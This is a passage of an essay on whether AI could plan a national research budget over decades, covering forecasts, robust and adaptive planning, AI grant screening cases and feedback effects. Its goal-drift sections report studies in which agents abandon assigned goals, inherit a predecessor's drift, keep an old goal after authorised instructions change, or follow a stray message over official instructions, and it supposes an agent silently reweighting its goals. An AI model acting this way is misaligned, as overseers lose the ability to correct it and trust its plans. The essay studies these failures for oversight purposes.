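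The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gives much later dates. The median expert puts AGI at 2050, if it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster says 2047. The institute's definition explains part of the difference, because it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running a research council is one of those occupations, so this definition is more relevant to a funder than the others. But the panel answered in April and May, and the institute says recent test results suggest its median expert underestimates progress.

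### Would a month-long agent manage a year?

Optimists argue that the last doublings will be the easiest. An agent that can work for a month already has to keep notes, notice its mistakes and change its plan. A year-long project mostly needs the same skills, so there may be little left to learn. Ngo suggested in 2023 that people can almost always break projects longer than a year into smaller tasks. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the 11.3 doublings to twenty working years would take 28 months instead of 45. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months. Forecasters disagree strongly about whether to expect this pattern, and small changes in the 10 per cent figure shift the dates a lot.

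The argument is persuasive for a large software project, because the program runs or fails along the way and an agent that works for a year gets thousands of corrections. Ngo's example of a very long project, the proof of Fermat's last theorem, also suits his argument because mathematicians can check each part of a proof before they finish the rest.

Setting a research budget also breaks down into smaller tasks, such as reading the evidence, estimating costs and drafting calls for proposals. An agent could do all of these well and still have to choose between physics and medicine, and it couldn't learn from the smaller tasks whether it had chosen correctly. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. Late feedback is therefore an obstacle that a longer task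 horizon doesn't remove.

Human officials face the same obstacle. They rely on general knowledge, experience over shorter periods, and argument. An AI system might combine these better than they do, perhaps quite soon, but it would then be difficult to show that it had.

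## How can a plan survive decades of change?

A funder can't check forecasts for 2056, but it can look for a way to divide the budget that does reasonably well even if those forecasts are wrong. Analysts have developed methods for doing this under "deep uncertainty". *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* uses that term for situations in which the parties don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, which outcomes matter most or how likely different conditions are. All three problems apply to research funding. The planner also has to stick to the goal for thirty years, which is difficult for both governments and AI agents.

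### Testing a strategy in many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, stop asking what the long-term future will bring. They ask which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests. Their approach, now known as robust decision making, has four steps:

1. The funder and its analysts agree on what they want and propose several strategies.
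2. A computer model estimates how each strategy performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. The analysts look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They revise the strategies to cope with those conditions and run the futures again.

Nobody has to agree on probabilities before the model runs. If a strategy fails in the model only when growth is slow and foreign partners leave, officials can then discuss whether that combination is likely enough to worry about.

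Planners can compare strategies by their regret, which is how much less benefit a strategy gives in a particular future than the best available strategy would. Suppose a funder can spend £100 million mostly on basic research, mostly on applied research, or half on each. The table gives invented benefits in £ million, with the regret in brackets.

| Strategy | Breakthroughs as frequent as before | Later government cancels slow projects | Breakthroughs rarer | Average benefit | Worst regret |
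|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly basic | 360 (0) | 15 (150) | 150 (5) | 175 | 150 |
| Mostly applied | 150 (210) | 165 (0) | 150 (5) | 155 | 210 |
| Half and half | 260 (100) | 95 (70) | 155 (0) | 170 | 100 |

Basic research has the best average if the three futures are equally likely, but the even split has the smallest worst regret. If the chance of cancellation were above about 37 per cent, with the other two futures as likely as each other, the even split would have the better average too. Nobody can predict how governments will behave in the 2040s precisely enough to tell a 33 per cent chance from a 37 per cent one.

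An odd weakness of regret is that it depends on which strategies are being compared. Suppose someone adds a gamble that produces £500 million if breakthroughs are as frequent as before, and nothing otherwise. The even split's worst regret rises to £240 million, while the basic strategy's stays at £150 million. The basic strategy now looks safest, although nothing about it has changed and the gamble's own worst regret is larger.

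Revising the strategies is therefore more useful than ranking them. The basic strategy fails when a later government cancels slow projects, so the funder could pay for each project in full at the start. It would then lose the right to stop bad projects early (a real option), which might reduce the benefits to £320 million and £120 million in the two futures without cancellation. If paying at the start raised the benefit under cancellation from £15 million to £100 million, the average benefit would be £180 million and the worst regret £65 million. The revised strategy would then beat all three original ones on both measures.

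### Deciding in advance when to change course

A strategy can also cope with change by specifying how it should be revised. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, advise planners to set out a long-term vision, commit only to short-term actions and establish a framework for later ones. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, explain that as conditions change, any action may reach an "adaptation tipping point", where it no longer meets its objectives. The planner draws the possible sequences of actions as a metro map, on which each line is a route to the same objective and the interchanges are places to switch between routes.

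To know when to switch, the planner watches signposts, measurements of how conditions are changing. A trigger is the signpost value at which the planner must act. The trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because the next action takes time. If a replacement takes 30 years to build, a trigger that goes off ten years before the old structure fails is 20 years too late.

Thames Estuary 2100, a plan of this kind, guides London's flood defences to the end of the century. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff check indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. The indicators include sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of homes at risk.

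One of the signposts is how often the Thames Barrier closes. The barrier is a row of steel gates across the river that keeps high tides out of London. Brand and Haigh write in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that it can close at most 50 times a year on average if engineers are to have enough time to maintain it. Raising the riverside walls upstream would let more high tides through safely, so the barrier would close less often. Brand, Haigh and their colleagues built a simulation of future closures, covering sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and the accuracy of flood forecasts. Because of its results, the planners moved the deadline for raising the walls from 2065 to 2050.

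The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the original plan favoured two options for the barrier's future, an upgrade at Woolwich or a new barrier at Long Reach. The first full review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had moved much closer together, so it kept every option open. It also moved the deadline for choosing from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time to build the chosen option by 2070. A planner who had committed to the option that looked best in 2012 would have gained little and lost the chance to reconsider.

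The 2040 deadline may already be too late. In August, The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. On those figures, the decision was due between 2020 and 2030. According to the same report, closures will reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the walls upstream. The Environment Agency has said publicly only that it is assessing its options. Regular reviews did detect the change, but detecting a change doesn't guarantee enough time to complete a slow project.

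A research funder could set triggers too. For example, it might restore physics grants if more than 3 per cent of physicists leave the country in each of two successive years. But research has few indicators as reliable as sea level. The physics of tides is well understood, and the sea mostly changes in one direction and can't be manipulated. Any research indicator that releases money is subject to Goodhart's law, because people then have a reason to manipulate it. Triggers would probably work better for keeping people and equipment in place than for deciding which field deserves more money.

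### Using AI to look for futures and strategies

Robust decision making needs many possible futures and strategies, and AI can produce both quickly. A language model can draft hundreds of futures in an hour, including combinations of events that a committee might not think of. It can also propose strategies for a computer model to test.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for computer programs in this way. Language models write candidate programs, an automatic test scores them, and the system develops the best ones further. Google reported that one of these programs, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, recovered about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity on average. A funder could search for budget rules in the same way.

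Google could test its rule against records of real workloads and then in its data centres. A funder would have only a simulator, and a thorough search would tend to find rules that score well because of the simulator's mistakes. Testing each rule in several simulators built on different theories would help, unless all the simulators shared the same mistake.

Critics can object that a strategy is robust only in the futures that someone imagined. Ten thousand simulations may vary growth, inflation and the rate of breakthroughs, yet include none in which the government abolishes the department that holds the budget. Adding AI may not help much. Five hundred scenarios from one language model may be variations on a dozen ideas, and other models could overlook the same possibilities because they learn from largely the same text.

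This objection is correct, but it applies at least as strongly to maximising expected benefit, which requires planners to list the possible futures and also give each one a probability. Robust decision making at least produces a statement of the conditions in which the plan fails, which outsiders can challenge. Signposts also help because they can detect a problem without identifying its cause. The number of barrier closures rises whether the reason is melting ice, heavier rain or worse forecasts. A count of departing physicists would likewise rise even if they left for reasons nobody had put in a scenario, but it would miss a problem that didn't affect the number of physicists.

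### When a planner has good reason to break its promises

A government may have a good plan and then gain by abandoning it, even if nothing unexpected happens. The economists Kydland and Prescott called this time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose it is best for everyone if nobody builds houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it won't protect any houses built there. Once the houses exist, though, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People expect this, so they don't believe the announcement and build anyway.

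Kydland and Prescott also used patents as an example. A government offers patents so that firms will pay to develop inventions. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, so a government that looked only at the future would cancel the patent. Firms that expected this would invent less.

A research funder has the same problem when it needs other people to invest. Suppose it promises twenty years of support for fusion research so that firms will build factories for the parts. If the firms build and the funder keeps its promise, the country gains £100 million. Once the factories exist, the funder could gain £120 million by ending its support and spending the money elsewhere. The firms can work this out, so they don't build, and the country gains only £40 million.

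This problem arises because the funder chooses the best action afresh at each review and other people know that it will. It differs from the reversals that hyperbolic discounting causes, because the funder's goal and discount rate stay the same throughout. An AI planner that recalculated the whole budget every year would be especially likely to cause the problem, because recalculating is so easy for it. Universities and firms would soon learn not to rely on its commitments.

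This seems to conflict with adaptive planning, which depends on changing course. Published triggers reduce the conflict. If the funder says at the start that support will end unless a prototype produces net power by 2040, firms can plan for that before they build, and ending support on those terms breaks no promise. When considering a change that no trigger covers, the funder needs to weigh the damage to its reputation.

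### When an agent drifts from its goal

An AI agent may also stop pursuing the goal it was given without anyone deciding that it should, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available shares fell into two groups, one suited to each goal, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

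Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no order to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent put into the right group without this pressure, minus the share it put there under pressure. For example, if the share fell from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, the score would be 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs for each of four models.

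When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, while agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other. The high scores may therefore partly reflect vague instructions. A human fund manager might also change course after a stream of complaints from the fund's stakeholders, and some people would call that good judgement.

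In a second experiment, the agents had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Agents were generally worse at selling shares they already held than at choosing new ones. The equivalent in a research budget would be an agent that puts new money into the right programmes but leaves outdated ones running.

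Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the agent's history with the same amount of meaningless text caused little drift, so length alone didn't explain it. Examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies caused more. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour is in their history, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

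Newer models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 quarters in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had them take over for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

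In a harder version with a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell what their predecessor had bought.

All the takeovers in the main test used the record of a single run, so a different record might have produced different results. The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency department, where most models recovered after a takeover. Menon and colleagues suggest that this task was simpler. Neither study tested anything like a national research budget, but both give funders a reason to be careful about what one model passes to the next.

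### One plan and many models

Over decades, a plan will pass from one AI model to another many times. Of the four models that Arike and colleagues tested in May 2025, only GPT-4o mini appeared in the study by Menon and colleagues ten months later, where it served as the weak predecessor. GPT-5.1, the most reliable model in that study, was out of date by November, when OpenAI's leading entry in ARC Prize's results was GPT-6.2.

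If a funder changed models once a year, its plan would pass through about 30 handovers by 2056. If each handover had an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the chance that all 30 did would be 74 per cent. With two handovers a year, it would be 55 per cent. A funder could avoid these handovers by keeping its own copy of a publicly downloadable model. But its scientific knowledge would become increasingly out of date, and the model would probably fall far behind newer ones.

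The plan therefore has to exist outside any model, in a form that a new model or official can use. The notebook failures in FM-Bench suggest that the plan needs a stable outline, with details that staff keep up to date. The table shows one possible arrangement, with invented examples.

| What to write down | Example | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, and how to trade its parts | How much growth is worth giving up for a year of healthy life | Ministers |
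| The discount rate | 3 per cent a year | The Treasury |
| Promises to outsiders | Ten years of support for an imaging centre | Ministers, after consulting those affected |
| Triggers | Restore physics grants if departures exceed 3 per cent for two years | Senior officials, with public notice |
| Assumptions and forecasts | 2 per cent of physicists leave each year after a cut | Officials, when evidence changes |
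| The current division of money | This year's budget for each programme | Officials, with advice from the agent |

The record also needs reasons and expected dates. Without them, a new model might recommend cancelling a slow project such as the aneurysm study shortly before its first results.

Menon and colleagues' results suggest giving a new model this record before it sees its predecessor's full history of actions. The funder could ask it to draft a budget from the record alone and compare the draft with the old model's. Officials would then have to explain any large difference before the new model took over. The instructions should also state that the goal applies to existing programmes as well as new money. In the investment test, GPT-5-mini followed its goal much better when the instructions said the budget included shares it already held.

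### Changing the plan or changing the goal

A thirty-year plan has to change often, and an agent can reasonably propose many of the changes. But it has no authority to change the goal, because that would mean deciding what the country is trying to achieve.

A single revision can both respond to evidence and change a plan's aims. The 2023 revision of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan moved deadlines in response to evidence about the climate. It also cut the number of aims from five to three and put more weight on environmental, social and economic benefits, whereas the original had concentrated on flooding. A public body made these changes openly, with its partners. An AI agent planning research funding could make a similar shift without announcing it, by changing how it scores programmes or which benefits it counts.

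When an agent proposes a new budget, a funder can test whether it has changed only the plan or also the goal. Officials combine the new evidence with the old goal, trade-offs and discount rate, and see whether the proposed budget still comes out best. If it does, the agent has changed only the plan. If it doesn't, either the agent has made a mistake or it is pursuing a different goal. For example, the agent might propose moving money from physics to medicine and cite a new study of hospital waiting times. If the study doesn't justify the move under the old trade-offs, and the agent hasn't made a mistake, it must be giving health more weight than ministers did.

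Agents must also accept a new goal when someone with authority sets one. After 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues changed the official instructions from maximising profits to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. In another test, the official instructions stayed the same, but the agent received an ordinary message with the opposite goal. The GPT-5 models always kept to the official goal, while the Gemini models usually followed the message. A funder would need to run both tests before relying on an agent, because a model that switches goals readily, as the Gemini models did, can pass the first test and fail the second.

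## What has happened when AI sorted research grants?

Research funders already use AI, mostly for smaller jobs than planning a budget. They use it to find reviewers, label projects by topic and, in a few places, pick out applications to reject. In the two cases that caused the most alarm, American officials used ChatGPT to choose humanities grants to cancel, and a British research network let an AI tool reject half of its applications before anybody had read them.

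### What funders use it for

The handbook *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025) draws on two years of work with 13 public and private funders on three continents and includes five case studies.

| Funder | What the AI does | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss National Science Foundation | Matches applications with reviewers | New applications |
| "la Caixa" Foundation, Spain | Scores applications before peer review | New applications |
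| Novo Nordisk Foundation, Denmark | Identifies the outputs of match-funded research | Completed research |
| Research Council of Norway | Assesses the effects of research on society | Completed research |
| Funders of British universities' block grants | Assesses the quality of journal articles | Completed research |

Only the la Caixa system directly affects whether an application gets money. The British case involves the most money, because funders use experts' grades of published work to help divide the block grants between universities. An AI system that graded the articles would influence each university's share, but it would be judging finished research. Aristodemou and colleagues used a model to sort projects in an OECD database by social goal, but funders had already chosen to support those projects.

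Newman-Griffis and colleagues don't recommend automated funding decisions, despite their paper's title, and they write that many attempts to use AI in research bring no meaningful benefit. Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, sees clear value in using AI to check deadlines, missing forms and spending limits, where the rules leave little to interpret. Judging whether a project fits the aims of a call is harder, and judging its merit is harder still.

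The Croatian Science Foundation's complaints board found reasonable grounds to suspect that reviewers in this year's competitions had used AI to write their reviews, according to srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. A funder that does not use AI to assess applications may therefore still receive reviews written by AI under reviewers' names.

### The case for automation

The volume of applications has become a problem for funders. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders were 57 per cent higher on average in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The growth ranged from 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 per cent for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic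 AI topple grant-funding systems?*. The institute's researchers think AI explains much of the rise because the rise began soon after ChatGPT's launch. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove this, and Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, points out that British researchers also have fewer grants to apply for in some areas and are under more pressure to win them.

The applications have also become harder to tell apart. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* found that only about 5 per cent of proposals for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships now score below the 70 per cent quality threshold, compared with about 20 per cent in earlier years. If the rise in applications and the higher pass rate apply to the same rounds, about 230 proposals now pass for every 80 that did before. Reviewers then have to choose among far more proposals that all look good,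 and panels were already poor at ranking the strongest ones.

Human reviewers also disagree with each other. The Croatian board found that reviewers' average scores sometimes differed by six points or more, even after the foundation asked them to reconcile their views. A single reviewer could keep a project from being funded by giving one criterion a 2 when the others gave it a 5. Applicants who lose funding this way have good reason to want more consistent scoring.

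Writing and reviewing failed applications also takes up time that researchers could spend on research. UKRI aims to cut the time it takes to process grants by at least half by 2031, and Salmon reports that the science minister, Chris McDonald, has described funding competitions as a "value-destroying activity".

These are good reasons to change the system, but AI screening could be a temporary fix. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* describes agents that could write and submit applications by themselves, using past successful applications as a guide. Producing one more application would then take almost no effort. If a funder's screening tool has also learned from past successes, it will reject fewer and fewer applications, because the applicants' agents are working from the same examples.

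Funders can also cope with large numbers of applications without using AI to judge them. UKRI plans to limit the number of applications in some competitions, often by setting a quota for each university. This shifts selection to universities, which may have less experience with it. UKRI will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications.

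### Screening with people behind it

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses three algorithms to look for weak applications to its biomedical research programme. Reviewers had complained that they often received immature proposals. According to *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, the algorithms suggest which proposals to remove, and a person oversees the result.

*When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes one round in which algorithms that had learned from successful past applications flagged 122 of 714 applications as having little chance of funding. Two people checked those and put 46 back into the competition. The foundation rejected the other 76 and sent the remaining 638 applications to specialist reviewers. Of those 638, 34 won funding.

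The two people overruled the algorithms in 38 per cent of the flagged cases, so they were clearly doing more than approving a list. If the flags had been final, 46 more applicants would have lost their chance of a specialist review. The tool also saved less work than its supporters might hope, because two people had to check 122 applications to reduce the number going to specialists by about 11 per cent.

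It is much harder to find out whether the foundation rejected applications that would have won funding. Of the applications that reached the specialists, 5.3 per cent were funded. At that rate, about four of the 76 rejected ones would have won, though the true number is probably lower because the algorithms and two people all rated them weak. The foundation could check by sending rejected applications to specialists anyway. But even if it sent all 76 and none succeeded, the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to 3.9 per cent, not far below the 5.3 per cent for the rest. The foundation would have to combine several years of results to be confident that its screening was harmless.

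### Comparing AI with panels

A screening tool can agree with a panel most of the time and still be useless. In the la Caixa round, only 34 of the 714 applications won, so a program that rejected every application would have matched the final decision 95 per cent of the time. A funder needs to know the tool's recall, the share of eventually successful applications that it lets through, which would be zero for that program.

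Researchers tested two ways of judging whether proposals fitted the priorities of a national funding call. The first, a simple program, looked for relevant keywords and gave more weight to words that few proposals used. The second, a language model, judged each proposal by its meaning. The researchers measured each method's recall on 959 proposals, treating the selection committee's decisions as correct.

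| Method | Recall | Chosen proposals it would have excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 79% | 68 |
| Language model | 46% | 175 |

Judging from the figures, the committee chose 323 proposals, so the language model would have excluded more than half of them. The keyword program had an advantage because the researchers had designed its list for that field, and another language model, or better instructions, might have done better. Applicants who know the keywords can also cheat easily by adding them to their proposals. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the more sophisticated tool makes fewer mistakes.

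UKRI is paying for more tests of this kind. The Open University's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a 12-month project, costing about £200,000, that uses real funded and unfunded UKRI applications. The project tests AI in four roles: removing weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, summarising the reviewers' opinions, and scoring separate criteria such as originality. The University of Sheffield's *Prof Mike Thelwall wins grant to use large language models* describes a second project, which will try to predict reviewers' scores with language models. The project runs its own copies of the models on secure computers, so unpublished ideas don't have to go to an outside company. Like UKRI's own trial on past applications, both projects measure AI against human judgements.

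An AI reviewer's consistency can also mislead. Suppose that each reviewer's score contains an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The average of n reviewers' scores then has an error variance of

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

Averaging the scores of ten people whose errors are independent cuts the error variance to a tenth, but averaging ten runs of one language model whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 cuts it only to 91 per cent of the original. The ten runs would agree closely, and a funder might mistake that agreement for accuracy. Using one AI reviewer alongside two people is more promising, provided it makes different mistakes from theirs.

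### Half the applications rejected unread

CRANE is a network of cyber security researchers led by the University of Oxford. Its £6 million comes from UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. In June, CRANE (2026) invited members to propose projects lasting up to nine months. It offered about £580,000 in total, enough for 11 projects of the largest size allowed.

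The call document described a conventional process in which reviewers from the network would assess proposals against seven criteria, including novelty, value for money and the importance of the security threat, and an award panel would then rank them. One paragraph allowed CRANE to use AI tools "in initial assessment", with reviewers accountable for their reviews and the panel responsible for the final ranking. CRANE (2026) also told applicants in an online talk that it might use AI in its evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations".

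On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half the proposals in a UKRI-funded call before any person saw them. Academics were dismayed, and some criticism was directed at UKRI. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had promised to redo the review.

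An AI tool may have been attractive partly because CRANE's timetable was short. Proposals of up to 4,000 words were due on 31 July and applicants were to hear the outcome by 11 September. That left six weeks, most of them in August, to find reviewers, collect their opinions and hold a panel meeting. The grants were also small, so it is reasonable to want to keep the cost of choosing them low.

The paragraph about AI tools arguably gave applicants fair warning, but someone who read that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews could reasonably expect to have a reviewer. Nobody reviewed the half of the proposals that the tool rejected. The panel still made the final ranking, as promised, but only of the remaining proposals. If CRANE's tool had the same recall as the language model in the test on 959 proposals, it would have removed about six of the 11 proposals that a panel would otherwise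 have picked. With the keyword program's recall, it would have removed about two.

One of the call's topics was how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and how to keep "meaningful human control" when people work with AI. The organisers evidently knew about the danger in general, but this didn't prevent it in their own process.

UKRI had promised in the same month to keep human judgement central to its funding decisions. In CRANE's case, the money had already passed to a university-led network with its own procedures. If UKRI wants its promise to cover such networks, it will need to include the promise in their grant terms. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) had advised UKRI nine months earlier to define the appropriate uses of AI in its evaluations, pilot them and make clear who is accountable.

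The second review could at least give other funders a measured error rate from a real competition, if CRANE doesn't tell the new reviewers which proposals the tool rejected and later publishes how many of those proposals the reviewers would fund.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the American government agency that funds work in history, literature and similar subjects. In January 2025, President Trump ordered an end to government programmes on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In early April, the NEH sent notices ending more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, writers and research groups.

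The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, had chosen the grants. Its lead investigators later admitted under oath that they had used ChatGPT to search for grants related in any way to DEI and picked which to end from the results, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The NEH's acting chairman signed the notices, but DOGE drafted and sent them.

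A question as broad as "related in any way" covers much of the humanities, where scholars often study particular peoples and religions. Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, gives one of the judge's examples, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union that officials labelled as DEI using ChatGPT. Only about 40 of the Biden administration's grants survived. This suggests that officials wanted to end almost all of them and used ChatGPT's labels to justify many of the cuts.

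Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued. Judge Colleen McMahon blocked the cancellations temporarily in July 2025 and permanently on 7 May 2026. She gave three grounds:

- **Authority:** Congress had set up the NEH's system of grants by law, and DOGE had no legal power to end them.
- **Free speech:** the government had picked out grants for the viewpoints they expressed, which the First Amendment forbids.
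- **Equal protection:** the government had treated the mere presence of characteristics such as race or religion as a reason to end a grant.

The government argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", so DOGE's use of AI didn't excuse conduct that would otherwise be unconstitutional. When Collins reported the ruling the next day, it was not yet clear whether the government would appeal.

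The use of AI was not itself one of the three grounds. Lawyers who read every application carefully and applied the same test would have broken the same rules, so a more accurate model wouldn't have helped the government. But ChatGPT did let a few people from outside the agency go through its grants quickly, without asking anyone who knew the work.

The ruling applies American constitutional law and doesn't bind funders elsewhere, but similar questions about responsibility have come up in Estonia. The Estonian Research Council plans to test AI on funding applications, and ERR News' *Prorector* reports objections from Mari Moora, the University of Tartu's vice rector for research. Human experts declare their conflicts of interest and risk their reputations if they act improperly. She argues that if an AI system's output influences a decision, it is harder to establish whether the decision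 was lawful and how an applicant could challenge it. Moora also wants the council to check how the system treats unconventional ideas and different research traditions.

Applicants can ask a human panel for its reasons, though panels don't always explain themselves well. In the American case, it took a lawsuit to reveal how officials had used ChatGPT, and few people would sue over a £50,000 grant. A funder could make it practical for applicants to challenge a rejection by keeping the exact instructions, the model version, the output and the name of the person who confirmed the rejection, and by giving applicants the records that concern them.

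### From single applications to a national budget

No AI system in these cases decided what share of a country's research money a field should get, or planned those shares over decades. The la Caixa tool estimates whether an application resembles past winners. UKRI's trials test whether AI would have reached the same decision as a past panel. Both judge one application at a time by criteria that somebody has already set, while a portfolio planner has to choose between fields and consider how those choices affect each other.

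Sorting applications one at a time can still change a portfolio. CRANE told its panel to consider the balance of topics, which included the security of robots and the reliability of AI-generated content. Suppose 60 proposals arrive, 20 on each of three topics, and a tool keeps the 30 with the highest scores. If it scores robot proposals slightly lower, perhaps only four of them reach the panel, which can't restore the balance because it never sees the other 16.

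Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a similar effect in human panels. They compare two studies of AI news systems. One covers a language with few speakers and has no data yet, while the other covers a widely used English-language system and has data and early results. A panel can reasonably call the second more feasible, but if panels always choose on those grounds, the language with few speakers "stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before". A tool trained on past winners would probably favor the same kind of proposal more uniformly than panels do, and the effect could build up over many funding rounds.

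The humanities case came closest to changing a whole portfolio. In its letters, the NEH said it was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction". Officials had chosen that direction before they used ChatGPT, and the labels helped them apply it one grant at a time. No one appears to have asked what American humanities research would look like in 2055 as a result.

Success at sorting applications would also be weak evidence that an AI system could plan a budget. The system could perfectly reproduce the rankings of every physics and medical panel and still have no basis for setting each panel's budget.

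## How can automated allocation go wrong over time?

An AI system could make sensible decisions in every funding round and still leave a country with weaker research after thirty years. Each round affects which laboratories survive, who applies next time and what data the next model learns from, so a small bias can grow. Human panels also favour applicants with past success, so a funder needs to know whether AI would make these problems worse and whether the proposed safeguards work.

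### Forecasts that come true because a funder acts on them

A forecast of how much a research field will produce can change how much it produces if a funder uses the forecast to allocate grants. Suppose a model predicts how many important results a field will produce over the next ten years, and the funder gives the field 20 grants if the prediction is 10 or more, and 5 grants otherwise. If the field would produce 12 results with 20 grants and 3 results with 5, then a prediction of 12 and a prediction of 3 would each turn out to be correct. But if the model predicts 3, nobody learns whether the other 15 grants would have done more good in this field than wherever they went.

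Researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes what people do and so makes the forecast wrong. In the 1950s, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, corrected him by showing that at least one forecast will still be right after publication if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

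Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. They call a model performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. Developers routinely retrain models on new data, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. After k rounds of retraining, the distance from the stable model is at most

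(εβ ÷ γ)ᵏ × the starting distance

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly a shift in the data affects training, and γ (not the discount factor here) how sharply the training error rises from its minimum. If εβ ÷ γ is 0.5 and the funder retrains the model at each four-year budget, less than 1 per cent of the distance remains after seven budgets. At 0.9, almost half may remain. At 1 or more, the model may never settle.

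A stable model may still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while the model is in use never contradict it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how much the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. An AI system's record of accurate predictions therefore doesn't prove that it divides research money well.

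*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes an approach in which developers try to model how people will respond to a prediction and adjust for it. To do this, a research funder would need to know what a neglected field would do with more money, and the simplest way to find out is to increase its funding.

### How equal fields drift apart

Small accidents can have large effects when past funding attracts more funding. A standard model of this is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times.

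Suppose two equally good fields start with one grant each, and each field's chance of winning the next grant is its share of all the grants so far. Whichever field wins first then has two of the three grants, so it has a two-thirds chance of winning the next. The chance that one field wins all of the first eight new grants is 22 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent if the funder tossed a coin each time.

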